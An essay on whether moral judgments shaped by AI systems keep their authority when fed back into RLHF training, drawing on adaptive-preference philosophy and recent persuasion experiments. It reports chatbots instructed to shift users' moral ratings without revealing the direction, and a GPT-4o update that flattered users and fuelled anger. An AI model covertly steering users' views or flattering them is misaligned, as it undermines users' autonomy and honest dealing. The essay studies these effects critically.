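# Adaptive preferences and the authority of AI-influenced moral judgments

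## How a model's influence returns as training data

An AI-influenced moral judgment is a judgment about right and wrong that a person would not hold, or would hold less strongly, without exposure to an AI system. Developers train AI models partly on people's judgments of which answers are good or bad, and experiments suggest that talking with the models changes people's judgments. A developer who collects new judgments for the next model may therefore be collecting effects of the last one. It is an open question whether such judgments keep their authority, meaning their claim to count when someone decides how the system should behave.

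Philosophers have debated a related question about adaptive preferences for decades. An adaptive preference is one that a person has because it fits the options she has, or thinks she has. For example, someone with no chance of going to university might decide that she never wanted to go. Some philosophers discount such preferences, and others warn against doing so. How far either position applies to AI depends on the kind of influence and the route by which it returns to training, and that route starts with ordinary engineering practice.

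### How human judgments enter training

A large language model begins as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. For some tasks, such as mathematics, a computer can check the answer. No such check exists for whether a reply is tactful or fair, so developers ask people. The best-known method of training on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the method into three steps. The developer first trains a model that can respond to users' questions, then collects people's preferences between answers and trains a second model to predict them. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model so that the second model scores its answers highly.

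The preferences mostly come as comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the one she thinks is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this for an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so much of the data's moral content came from what the workers already thought.

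*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) represents each entry in the training dataset as a prompt, two answers and a label for the winner. The entry doesn't record the rater's reasons or how she came by them. Lambert adds that the winning answer need not be good, since it only had to beat the alternatives shown.

From these entries the developer learns a reward function, which is a rule that gives each action or outcome a number. Training then tries to make that number as high as possible. In RLHF the rule is itself a neural network, the reward model, and developers usually fit it with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is:

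P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting uses the formula in reverse to estimate scores from raters' choices. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the fit puts A roughly one point ahead. If 73 in 100 pick B a year later, the same procedure puts B roughly one point ahead regardless of why the raters changed, and the language model learns to write answers like B.

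Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that learning with this formula treats a person as a noisy maximiser, someone who has a definite ranking of the options but makes random errors in acting on it. They object that training a system to match rewards learned this way presumes static preferences. They argue that once a person's preferences change, it is unclear what it means to align a system with her.

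Companies collect feedback from users as well as paid raters, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and sometimes by showing a user two replies and asking which she prefers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company added thumbs data from ChatGPT users to the reward signals for an update of GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. Trials with a small number of users had raised no alarm, because those users seemed to like the model. The company began to withdraw the update within days. The episode concerned tone and emotional support more than moral questions, and nobody measured whether users' moral views had changed. Still, users'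 approval went into the reward and probably helped to change how the model treated everyone.

Developers also ask people about rules. If a model is trained to follow a written set of principles, a judgment about one sentence of that document can affect its answers to many questions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports a project that gathered the public's preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a plain-language "constitution", and fine-tuned a language model to adhere to it. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company revises it based on deployment experience and public feedback, and uses it as a shared framework for training and evaluation.

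For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to rank four model-written answers to each prompt and explain their choices. The prompts were ones on which people could reasonably differ. Researchers turned the rankings and explanations into proposals for changing the Spec. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others aside, so the participants' judgments affected the rules only through the company's own review. In follow-up work, OpenAI had participants rate six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, which records what someone cares about in more detail than a ranking does.

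In the 2025 study, OpenAI compared the public's rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The company acknowledges that this model had earlier been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. So older human judgments helped set the standard against which OpenAI compared the new ones.

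### Retraining and the loop

Retraining means running some or all of these steps again, on new data, to produce the next version of the model. Frequent retraining helps keep the reward model accurate. The reward model learns from answers that an early model wrote, most of which score low. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that its scores can drift away from people's real preferences once training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. To correct this, developers have the improved model write new answers, ask people to judge them, refit the reward model and train the language model again. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week, giving crowdworkers the new model each time. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

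Lambert describes a working assumption in the field that the best preference data are judgments of answers from the current family of models. If so, an archive of comparisons made before people used assistants would be poor training material, whatever its other merits.

Because developers keep collecting new human judgments, a model's influence can return as training data. People talk with a model about a sick parent or an upcoming vote, and some of them change their views. Those people, or others like them, then rate answers, press thumbs buttons and fill in surveys. The developer fits a reward function to their current views and uses it to train the next model, which people then talk with in turn.

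Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish this from model collapse, the better-known problem in which models deteriorate because they train on other models' text. A developer can fight model collapse by filtering out machine-written text, keeping old data or commissioning new data from people. These measures can keep a dataset clean, but they cannot make people independent again, because a person whose views have already shifted will supply genuine human data that carry the shift. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not treat all such influence as harm, since AI advice may also show people alternatives they would not otherwise have considered.

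Some influence may come from the act of rating itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that how people are asked can change their answer. In one classic experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the odds were the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking for a preference already intervenes in it. Lambert lists as an open question whether repeatedly labelling preference data changes the labeller's own preferences.

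It is hard to know how much of a current model's moral behaviour passes through this loop. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, so the people whose judgments count most are not a sample of users. AI models now provide part of the feedback, but outsiders do not know how much. This lengthens the loop but does not necessarily break it, since human judgments may have shaped the model that gives the feedback. On the human side, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most studies record whether people consult AI systems, or would be willing to, and that few observe people relying on them in decisions that matter.

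### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people rate from 0 to 10 how acceptable it is for a kidney allocation rule to count a patient's past drinking against her. People start at 4, and the model's answers correspond to an 8. In each round, people talk with the model and move 20% of the way towards its answers. The developer then retrains the model, moving it 50% of the way towards people's new view.

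In the first round, people's judgments rise from 4 to 4.8 and the model's fall from 8 to 6.4. In the second, people's reach 5.12 and the model's 5.76. The right-hand half of the table shows the same example, except that the developer ignores the new judgments and moves the model halfway to the original 4 each round.

| Round | People (model fitted to current view) | Model | People (model fitted to original 4) | Model |
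|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 4.80 | 6.40 | 4.80 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5.12 | 5.76 | 5.04 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.50 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| In the long run | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Each round, people close 20% of the gap between them and the model, and the model then closes half of what remains. The gap therefore shrinks to 40% of its size, from 4 to 1.6 and then to 0.64. People move 0.8, then 0.32, then 0.128, and so on, for a total of 1.33, which takes them from 4 to 5.33. This is a weighted average of the starting positions, with two thirds of the weight on the people and one third on the model. If the developer never retrained the model, people would drift all the way to 8. Retraining on shifted judgments therefore limits the model's influence but also makes part of it permanent.

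Fitting the model to the original 4 eventually removes the influence, but the model still affects people's judgments until then. They rise to 5.04, and then the model pulls them back down.

The arithmetic doesn't settle which of these outcomes is better, because the numbers would be the same whatever put the model at 8. Perhaps its answers contained a consideration that most people had missed. Then people at 5.33 have learned something, and a developer who holds the model to 4 is training against what they learned. Or perhaps a company with an interest in the matter arranged for the model to stand at 8. Then a third of the company's position survives in everyone's view long after the arrangement has ended. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the process behind a change of preference to separate permissible changes from manipulation.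 On the account it takes up, learning is acceptable, while influence a person is unaware of leaves her with a preference whose origin she cannot correctly understand. A scale from 0 to 10 doesn't record that process, so choosing a baseline to fit to, whether 4, 5.33 or something else, requires a moral judgment before a technical one.

The example also leaves out confidence, which *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) includes in a mathematical model. One AI adviser and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user combines her own noisy measurements with the adviser's estimate, which she treats as independent evidence. But the adviser formed that estimate by pooling the users' estimates, including hers, so she counts her own evidence twice and becomes more confident than her measurements warrant. In the next round, the adviser pools that excess confidence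 too.

The outcome depends on λ₁, the weight the adviser gives to each user, and λ₂, the weight each user gives to the adviser. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate reaches the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. Above 1, this almost surely does not happen, and in their numerical runs just above the threshold, the group settled on a false value every time. With 100 users, weights slightly above one tenth on both sides are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues warn that this does not mean any large group must fall into error, because people tend to give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows.

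They call the end state lock-in. For moral judgments, this can mean that training keeps a set of judgments in place and makes them harder to revise later. The mathematics applies only partly to moral judgments, because it assumes a true value and measurements that point towards it, and it is controversial whether either exists for the kidney rule. The double counting applies more easily, since someone who gets her own opinion back from an assistant may well mistake it for a second opinion.

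Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had a second instance of it act as an authority that summed up the group's beliefs and broadcast the result. On one of the four topics, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, beliefs that started in two camps had moved close together after 200 rounds. The researchers set how much the simulated people trusted the authority, so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not show how real users behave. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models, they found that the range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time instead. A release can also change who uses a product and what for, so the timing is consistent with the feedback loop but does not establish it.

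### Four versions of one case

In a second invented case, Ana at first judges that a kidney allocation rule may not take past drinking into account. After months of using an assistant, she judges that it may. When the developer next collects comparisons, she sees one answer that defends such a rule and one that rejects it, and she picks the one that defends it. The dataset gains the same entry however her view changed, and it could have changed in at least four ways.

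The assistant argued to Ana that when two patients need the same kidney, and one of them could have avoided needing it, the other has the stronger claim. She can restate this argument in her own words and assess it. She has considered whether heavy drinking is a choice or an illness, and has decided that the argument holds in at least some cases.

*Hidden persuasion.* Ana does not know that whoever deployed the assistant had instructed it to move her towards accepting the rule. Some of what she read may have been true, and she may be able to repeat it. But the assistant showed it to her because of that instruction, and would have shown her something else if that had seemed likely to move her further.

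Ana came to accept the rule through repetition. Whenever the topic was transplants, the assistant used phrases such as "responsible recipients" and "patients who looked after themselves", but nobody argued for the rule. After some months, both the phrases and the rule seemed natural to her. If a friend asks why she accepts it, she can only repeat the phrases.

*Missing option.* Ana often asked how a hospital might allocate kidneys. Each time, the assistant listed several rules, all of which gave some weight to drinking. She has come to think that a rule that ignores drinking would be unfair. This version is the closest to an adaptive preference, because her judgment has come to fit the options she thinks exist. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno raise a related worry about assistants that supply a single answer instead of a range of considered options. The omission can also recur when the developer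 collects judgments. If a model writes both answers in a comparison, and both give weight to drinking, Ana can only pick the rule she finds less harsh, and the developer will record that choice as her preference.

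## What experiments show about AI influence on moral judgment

All four versions of Ana's case assume that talking with an assistant can change a moral judgment. Researchers had some evidence of this within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received answers on both sides. They showed each participant one of these answers and then asked about the trolley problem. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in another version, pushes a bystander into its path. Participants' judgments leaned towards the advice they had happened to read. About 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made also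 leaned towards it.

Those participants read a screenshot and answered once, and the analysis left out more than half of them because they could not identify the advice or its source. In two preprints from 2026, by contrast, people had real conversations with a model and judged the same cases again two weeks later.

### Ratings of wrongdoing after a short conversation

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of misconduct and rated how immoral each was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. The researchers chose scenarios that pilot participants had rated near the middle of the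 scale, so ratings could move in either direction.

After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. For four of the scenarios, the conversation was about the misconduct. The researchers instructed the model, ByteDance's Doubao, to lower ratings above 5, raise ratings below 5, and move ratings of exactly 5 in a random direction. To raise a rating, the model was to bring up matters such as foreseeable harm or the duties of a role. To lower one, it could mention pressure on the wrongdoer or reversible consequences. The researchers told it not to reveal the direction. For the other four scenarios, participants talked with a neutral chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Forty-seven of the 53 participants rated all eight scenarios again 14 to 16 days later.

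| Conversation | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 people appear in the first row because the other 21 had not given a low rating to any of the scenarios they discussed. By the follow-up, ratings had moved by about 1.5 points in the stricter direction and 0.7 in the more lenient direction. Both changes were statistically significant, but the small changes after neutral conversations were not.

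Teng and colleagues also report the changes as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations (a measure of spread). For the stricter direction at follow-up, the abstract gives 2.069 and the main text 2.269. Both are high for these means, since dividing the 1.5-point rise by the average standard deviation of the ratings at the two times gives about 1. The raw points are therefore a safer guide to the size of the effect.

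Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, but the chatbot had little influence on these ratings. Right after the conversations, punishment ratings had moved slightly more in the persuasion condition than in the neutral one, but two weeks later the difference had disappeared. When Teng and colleagues analyzed the two directions separately, they found that arguments for a stricter view were associated with significantly higher punishment ratings at follow-up, though not right after the conversations. Arguments for leniency had no significant effect at either time. The researchers note that their instructions to the model targeted immorality ratings. A developer who had asked these participants only about punishment would have seen much less influence than one who had asked how wrong the acts were.

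Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but these ratings are weak evidence for that. The researchers did not ask participants whether the chatbot was trying to change their minds, and a person can find a speaker convincing while knowing which side the speaker is on. Whether unnoticed influence undermines a person's autonomy is a separate question.

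A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot always argued for a lower rating after a high one and a higher rating after a low one. People's ratings vary somewhat from one occasion to the next even without AI. If someone who would usually give the manager a 6 happens to give him an 8 today, her next rating will probably be nearer 6, whatever anyone tells her. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In this experiment, it would have moved ratings in the same direction as the chatbot's arguments.

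The stable average in the neutral condition doesn't remove this worry, because high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise, and the two can cancel out. The same problem affects an overall index that Teng and colleagues use to compare the conditions. In the persuasion condition, the index always counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, so regression to the mean adds up. In the neutral condition, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression largely cancels out.

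Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral scenarios into those rated above 5 and those rated below 5. From the first rating to the second, ratings changed significantly more after persuasion than after a neutral conversation in both directions, though the result for leniency was barely significant (p = 0.045). This supports an immediate effect, but people in the neutral condition talked about topics such as pets, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the scenario for five more minutes.

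The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while those that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two conditions also narrowed, as one would expect if the neutral ratings were drifting down to the level the persuaded ratings had already reached. Comparing the change from the first rating to the follow-up in both conditions would show how much of the effect survived, but the published check does not include that comparison. The claim that the effect grew over the two weeks is weaker still, since none of the differences between the second rating and the follow-up in the persuasion condition was significant.

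### Rules and consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem by assigning the direction of influence at random. They built two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. The other reasoned from utilitarian principles, which hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

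In the first of two studies, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions and gave a final judgment on each. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. Another 34 people started but did not finish all three sessions.

Each of the 20 dilemmas described a harmful act and asked whether it was appropriate. A simple count of the answers would be hard to interpret, because a person may approve of a harmful act because she cares a great deal about its good results or because the harm doesn't trouble her much. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, which estimates the two tendencies separately using two kinds of dilemma. In ten dilemmas, the harm brings about a greater good, so a concern for rules and a concern for outcomes lead to different answers. Breaking a man's arm to save several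 lives would be an example. In the other ten, a similar harm achieves too little to justify it, such as breaking his arm to save a parked car from a scratch, so both concerns lead to rejection.

The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability U. When she doesn't, she rejects the act because it is harmful with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. When both concerns agree, she rejects the act with probability U + (1 − U)D. When they conflict, judging by outcomes leads her to accept it, and the probability of rejection is only (1 − U)D. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves U, so:

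U = P(reject, concerns agree) − P(reject, concerns conflict)

D = P(reject, concerns conflict) / (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten acts when the concerns agree and six of the ten when they conflict. Her U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her D is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If she later rejects only three of the conflicting cases, U rises to 0.6 while D falls only to 0.75. Her aversion to harm has weakened much less than her tendency to judge by outcomes has grown. If U is 1, the formula for D divides by zero, so the researchers had to exclude one person who gave only utilitarian answers in the last session.

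The published scores appear to be standardised, with 0 close to the average over all people and sessions and 1 roughly equal to one standard deviation.

| Version discussed with | Tendency | A week before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
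| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The deontological and utilitarian versions each strengthened the tendency that matched their principles by more than 0.8 and had no significant effect on the other. After two weeks, about 70% of the deontological increase and 80% of the utilitarian increase remained. The decline was significant only for the deontological tendency.

This study can support a causal conclusion because it randomly assigned each person to a version of the model. Regression to the mean, practice and seeing the dilemmas two or three times should have affected both groups alike, so they cannot easily explain why the groups diverged. Because the study had no group without AI, it cannot determine how either group would have compared with people who had not talked to a model.

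Lyu and colleagues conclude from the two-week result that people had internalised the arguments and were not just going along with the model. That is possible, but the final session reused the 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed. People who remembered the verdicts they had reached would also show a lasting change, even if they had not become more utilitarian or more rule-bound about anything else. The researchers chose a two-week gap partly to limit such memories.

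Their second study, on judgments about other subjects, had 274 American participants and did include a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, people who talked with the deontological version scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on the deontological tendency and 0.75 lower on the utilitarian one. The utilitarian version raised the utilitarian tendency by 0.67 standard deviations and left the deontological one about the same.

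All participants then read 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, legal euthanasia and the torture of terrorists, and rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. No one had discussed these policies with the model. Lyu and colleagues predicted that stronger deontological tendencies would make people wary of new policies in general, since supporting a change can feel like taking part in any wrong it leads to. They calculated an indirect effect by multiplying the model's effect on people's deontological scores by the relation between those scores and views of each policy. This effect was negative, at about 0.2 to 0.5 points, for agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and for intention to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian version had no significant indirect effect on any policy through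 the utilitarian tendency, perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about what they will be.

An indirect effect is weaker evidence than a difference between the groups' policy ratings, because people were randomly assigned to models but not to deontological scores. People with high scores may oppose new policies for some other reason, such as religion or general caution, in which case raising someone's score would not change their vote. The policy questions also came in the same session as the conversations, so it is unknown whether any influence on the answers would have lasted two weeks. If the effect is real, a developer could not find influenced judgments just by looking for topics people had discussed with the model.

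### Persuasion and writing assistants

Larger experiments have tested AI influence on political opinions, many of which are partly moral. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compare AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader and rated it again. The persuader was randomly assigned to be a model or a human, and other participants had a neutral chat instead. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

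In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made the model write at about the speed and length of the debaters, which cut its average reply from 294 words in the first experiment to about 51. The model no longer outperformed the debaters, who had since received extra coaching. The models' advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information they can supply in a short time. In another experiment, they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity, which suggests that their influence can extend to what people do.

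A model can also influence people who never ask for its opinion. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied this using a program that suggested how to continue a sentence. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions that favoured testing. Afterwards, the views of those who had received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who had accepted none of the suggested words.

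A third group, who read a list of the model's arguments before writing, changed their views less than the people who received suggestions as they wrote. If the arguments alone had caused the change, the list should have changed people's views about as much. Williams-Ceci mentions several other explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that one side's points come to mind more easily. Any of these would make the influence more like the version of Ana's case in which she came to accept the rule through repetition than the one in which she assessed an argument.

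The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered genetically modified organisms and fracking as well as two plainly moral topics, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. The researchers had measured opinions weeks before the writing task, and again found that people who wrote with the model shifted towards its side, while those who wrote without it did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who received AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they don't show whether the change lasts or builds up with use.

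### Whether warnings help

People may be unable to discount a model's influence even when they know about it, so a warning may not protect their judgments. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before the writing task that the suggestions were biased, and told others afterwards. Dolan reports that neither measure reduced the shift.

Warnings worked better in conversations about politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a model that tried to change their view. Some first received a warning that developers and others can prompt a model to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by about 48%. Adding which side the model would take made no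 detectable difference.

Like Teng and colleagues, Orchinik and Rand usually had the model argue against a participant's first answer, and they note that the overall change is therefore not a clean measure of persuasion. The estimate of the warning's effect is cleaner, because participants were randomly assigned to see it or not. The 48% figure may even understate the protection. If regression to the mean caused some of the change, the warning could not have prevented that part, so it must have removed a larger share of the rest.

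*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for personal moral conflicts. In the experiment, 2,610 people described a real dispute of their own to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a banner that also said such agreement can harm relationships. Both banners lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither reliably changed how strongly people believed they had been in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The estimates do not rule out a small benefit, a reduction of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation in people's belief that they had been right.

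These experiments differ in too many ways to say firmly why their results differ. A warning may help when a person faces an opponent's arguments, because she can then look for what the opponent has left out. It may help less when the model agrees with her, or when the model's suggestions become part of her own writing. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling their banners did not reduce. This matters for the loop between people and models, because a warning label might not have protected users' judgments from the flattering GPT-4o update.

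A successful warning may make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones, so anyone who uses their judgments afterwards can't assume that a smaller change of opinion is a better-founded one. Orchinik and Rand found that warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, but they leave it to future research whether such warnings would also weaken beneficial persuasion.

### Ordinary use and good reasons

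In all the experiments after 2023 described here, researchers told the model either which side to take or to take the user's side. Most people use assistants without such an instruction. They bring up their own topics, and the model may give several views or decline to pick one. But they may use assistants for years, while Lyu and colleagues gave people one session and Teng and colleagues gave them about 20 minutes of persuasion in total. Multiplying these results would not give a reliable estimate of the effect of long use, because small shifts might add up, fade between conversations, or cancel out when people also talk with friends and read the news. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with general-purpose chatbots shifted political views, so assistants may have some influence without deliberate steering. How far ordinary assistants change moral judgments over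 years is still unknown, and a two-week follow-up is too short to find out.

It is also unclear how often participants changed their minds for good reasons. A lasting change may not be well founded, since people can hold a prejudice as firmly as a sound conclusion. Counting the facts in a conversation doesn't settle the question either, because a participant may assess ten claims carefully or simply be overwhelmed by their number.

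Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with one of two versions of an AI, which led them towards opposite answers on dilemmas where rules and outcomes conflict. If such a dilemma has a better answer, the two groups cannot both have moved towards it, so at least some of the change must have depended on which side people happened to hear. The same reasoning applies to the contradictory advice in the earlier ChatGPT experiment.

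But this does not mean that people in either group were irrational. The deontological version may have reminded one group that the victim had not consented, and the utilitarian version may have reminded the other that more people would die if nobody acted. Both considerations are relevant, and someone who hears only one may respond sensibly to it. A further session in which each group discussed the dilemmas with the other version could help to distinguish this from simple acceptance of the model's view. If people had only been missing the other consideration, the two groups' judgments should move closer together. If they had adopted the first view they heard and stopped looking for objections, most of the gap should remain.

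## Why adapted preferences were thought to lose their claim

The origin of a view does not usually show whether it is right. A person may have learned that smoking causes cancer from an unreliable uncle, but the claim is still true. The debate on adaptive preferences began with cases where the origin of a preference does seem to matter, because someone uses the preference to justify the same arrangement that produced it.

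### The fox and the grapes

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster presented this case in the early 1980s as a problem for utilitarianism. Many utilitarians measure well-being by how far people get what they want. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, asked why satisfying wants should be the criterion of justice when wants may themselves be "shaped by a process that preempts the choice". His example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes, declares them sour and loses interest in them. In his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster considers how a utilitarian would assess an arrangement that keeps the fox from the grapes. The argument runs as follows:

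1. An arrangement is justified if it satisfies people's wants at least as well as the alternatives would.
2. The fox does not want the grapes, so keeping him from them leaves none of his wants unsatisfied.
3. By this standard, keeping him from them costs nothing.
4. But the fox thinks the grapes sour because he believes that he cannot have them.
5. His lack of interest is therefore an effect of the arrangement, and it is hard to see how it could also justify the arrangement.

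It follows only that anyone who wants to defend the fox's exclusion from the grapes needs a reason other than the fox's preferences. Whether the fox ought to have the grapes is still open, since they might belong to someone else or really be sour.

The problem gets worse if people come to prefer whatever arrangement they live under. Suppose people living in the countryside prefer it, but would prefer the city if they lived there. Giving people what they want then means keeping whichever arrangement is already in place. Elster thinks any utilitarianism that uses only preference rankings breaks down here. A utilitarian who can measure amounts of satisfaction can avoid this problem by comparing how satisfied people would be in the countryside, with country tastes, and in the city, with city tastes, though Elster thinks this kind of utilitarianism has more serious problems of its own. A reward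 model doesn't allow the same comparison, because its scores predict raters' choices and not how well off people would be.

Adaptation can even make an improvement look like a loss. Elster discusses a finding from *The American Soldier*, a study of US troops, that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. Perhaps good prospects raised their hopes too high. Elster suggests that soldiers with poor prospects may instead have stopped wanting promotion, and those with better prospects may have started wanting it again. If so, a survey of satisfaction would have favoured the services where promotion was least common.

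### What Elster distinguished from adaptation

Elster's chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) distinguishes adaptation from several other processes that can bring people's wants into line with what is possible. He did not think that all of these other processes undermine a preference.

Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by building on a point the economist Amartya Sen made about people who are reluctant to leave a familiar place. A farm labourer may stay in the countryside although factory work in the city pays more. Suppose he moves and comes to prefer the city. He may have learned what city life offers, or he may have resigned himself to it. To tell which, Elster asks what would happen if the labourer went back. If he has learned something, he will still prefer the city, whereas if he has merely adapted, he will come to prefer the countryside again.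 Elster grants that the test is imperfect, because addictions can also be irreversible and someone who learns still more may change his mind again.

By this test, the changes that Lyu and colleagues still found two weeks after people had talked with a model look more like learning than adaptation. But Elster's caveat about addiction also applies, since a change can last even if the person's understanding hasn't improved.

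People can also change their wants on purpose. Stoics and Buddhists recommend this, and Elster does not object, because someone who plans her character this way acts on a desire about her own desires. Adaptation happens without the person's awareness, driven by the discomfort of wanting something she can't have. The results may also differ. Someone who adapts tends to disparage what is out of reach, and often gives up more than she needs to, whereas someone who plans her character tries to appreciate what she has. In Elster's example, a man in an imperfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. In general, though, the two can be told apart only by how the change came about. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster distinguishes them in several ways that do not coincide, and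 instead defines adaptation by influence that works only if it stays hidden.

Precommitment reverses the causal order of adaptation. Someone who precommits restricts her own options to protect a preference she already has, as some people marry partly to make it harder to leave on a whim. Suppose Ana had decided long ago that a kidney allocation rule must take past drinking into account, and told her assistant not to list any other kind. She would see the same lists as in the missing-option version of her case, but her judgment would have caused the omission rather than resulted from it. Elster warns that precommitment can turn into adaptation. A person who shuts out the alternatives may end up keeping her preference only because she never encounters them.

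In manipulation, someone else deliberately shapes what a person wants. Elster quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who asks whether the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster agrees that a ruler benefits when subjects are content, but he denies that this benefit explains their contentment. They adapt because constant frustration would be unbearable, and the ruler benefits without having arranged it. Following the historian Paul Veyne, Elster even doubts that rulers can instil such attitudes on purpose, and suggests that they succeed only when they are not trying.

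The experiments with AI are evidence against extending that doubt to influence in general. Whoever deploys an assistant can apparently change people's judgments deliberately, although changing someone's rating of a fictional manager is much easier than making her love her ruler.

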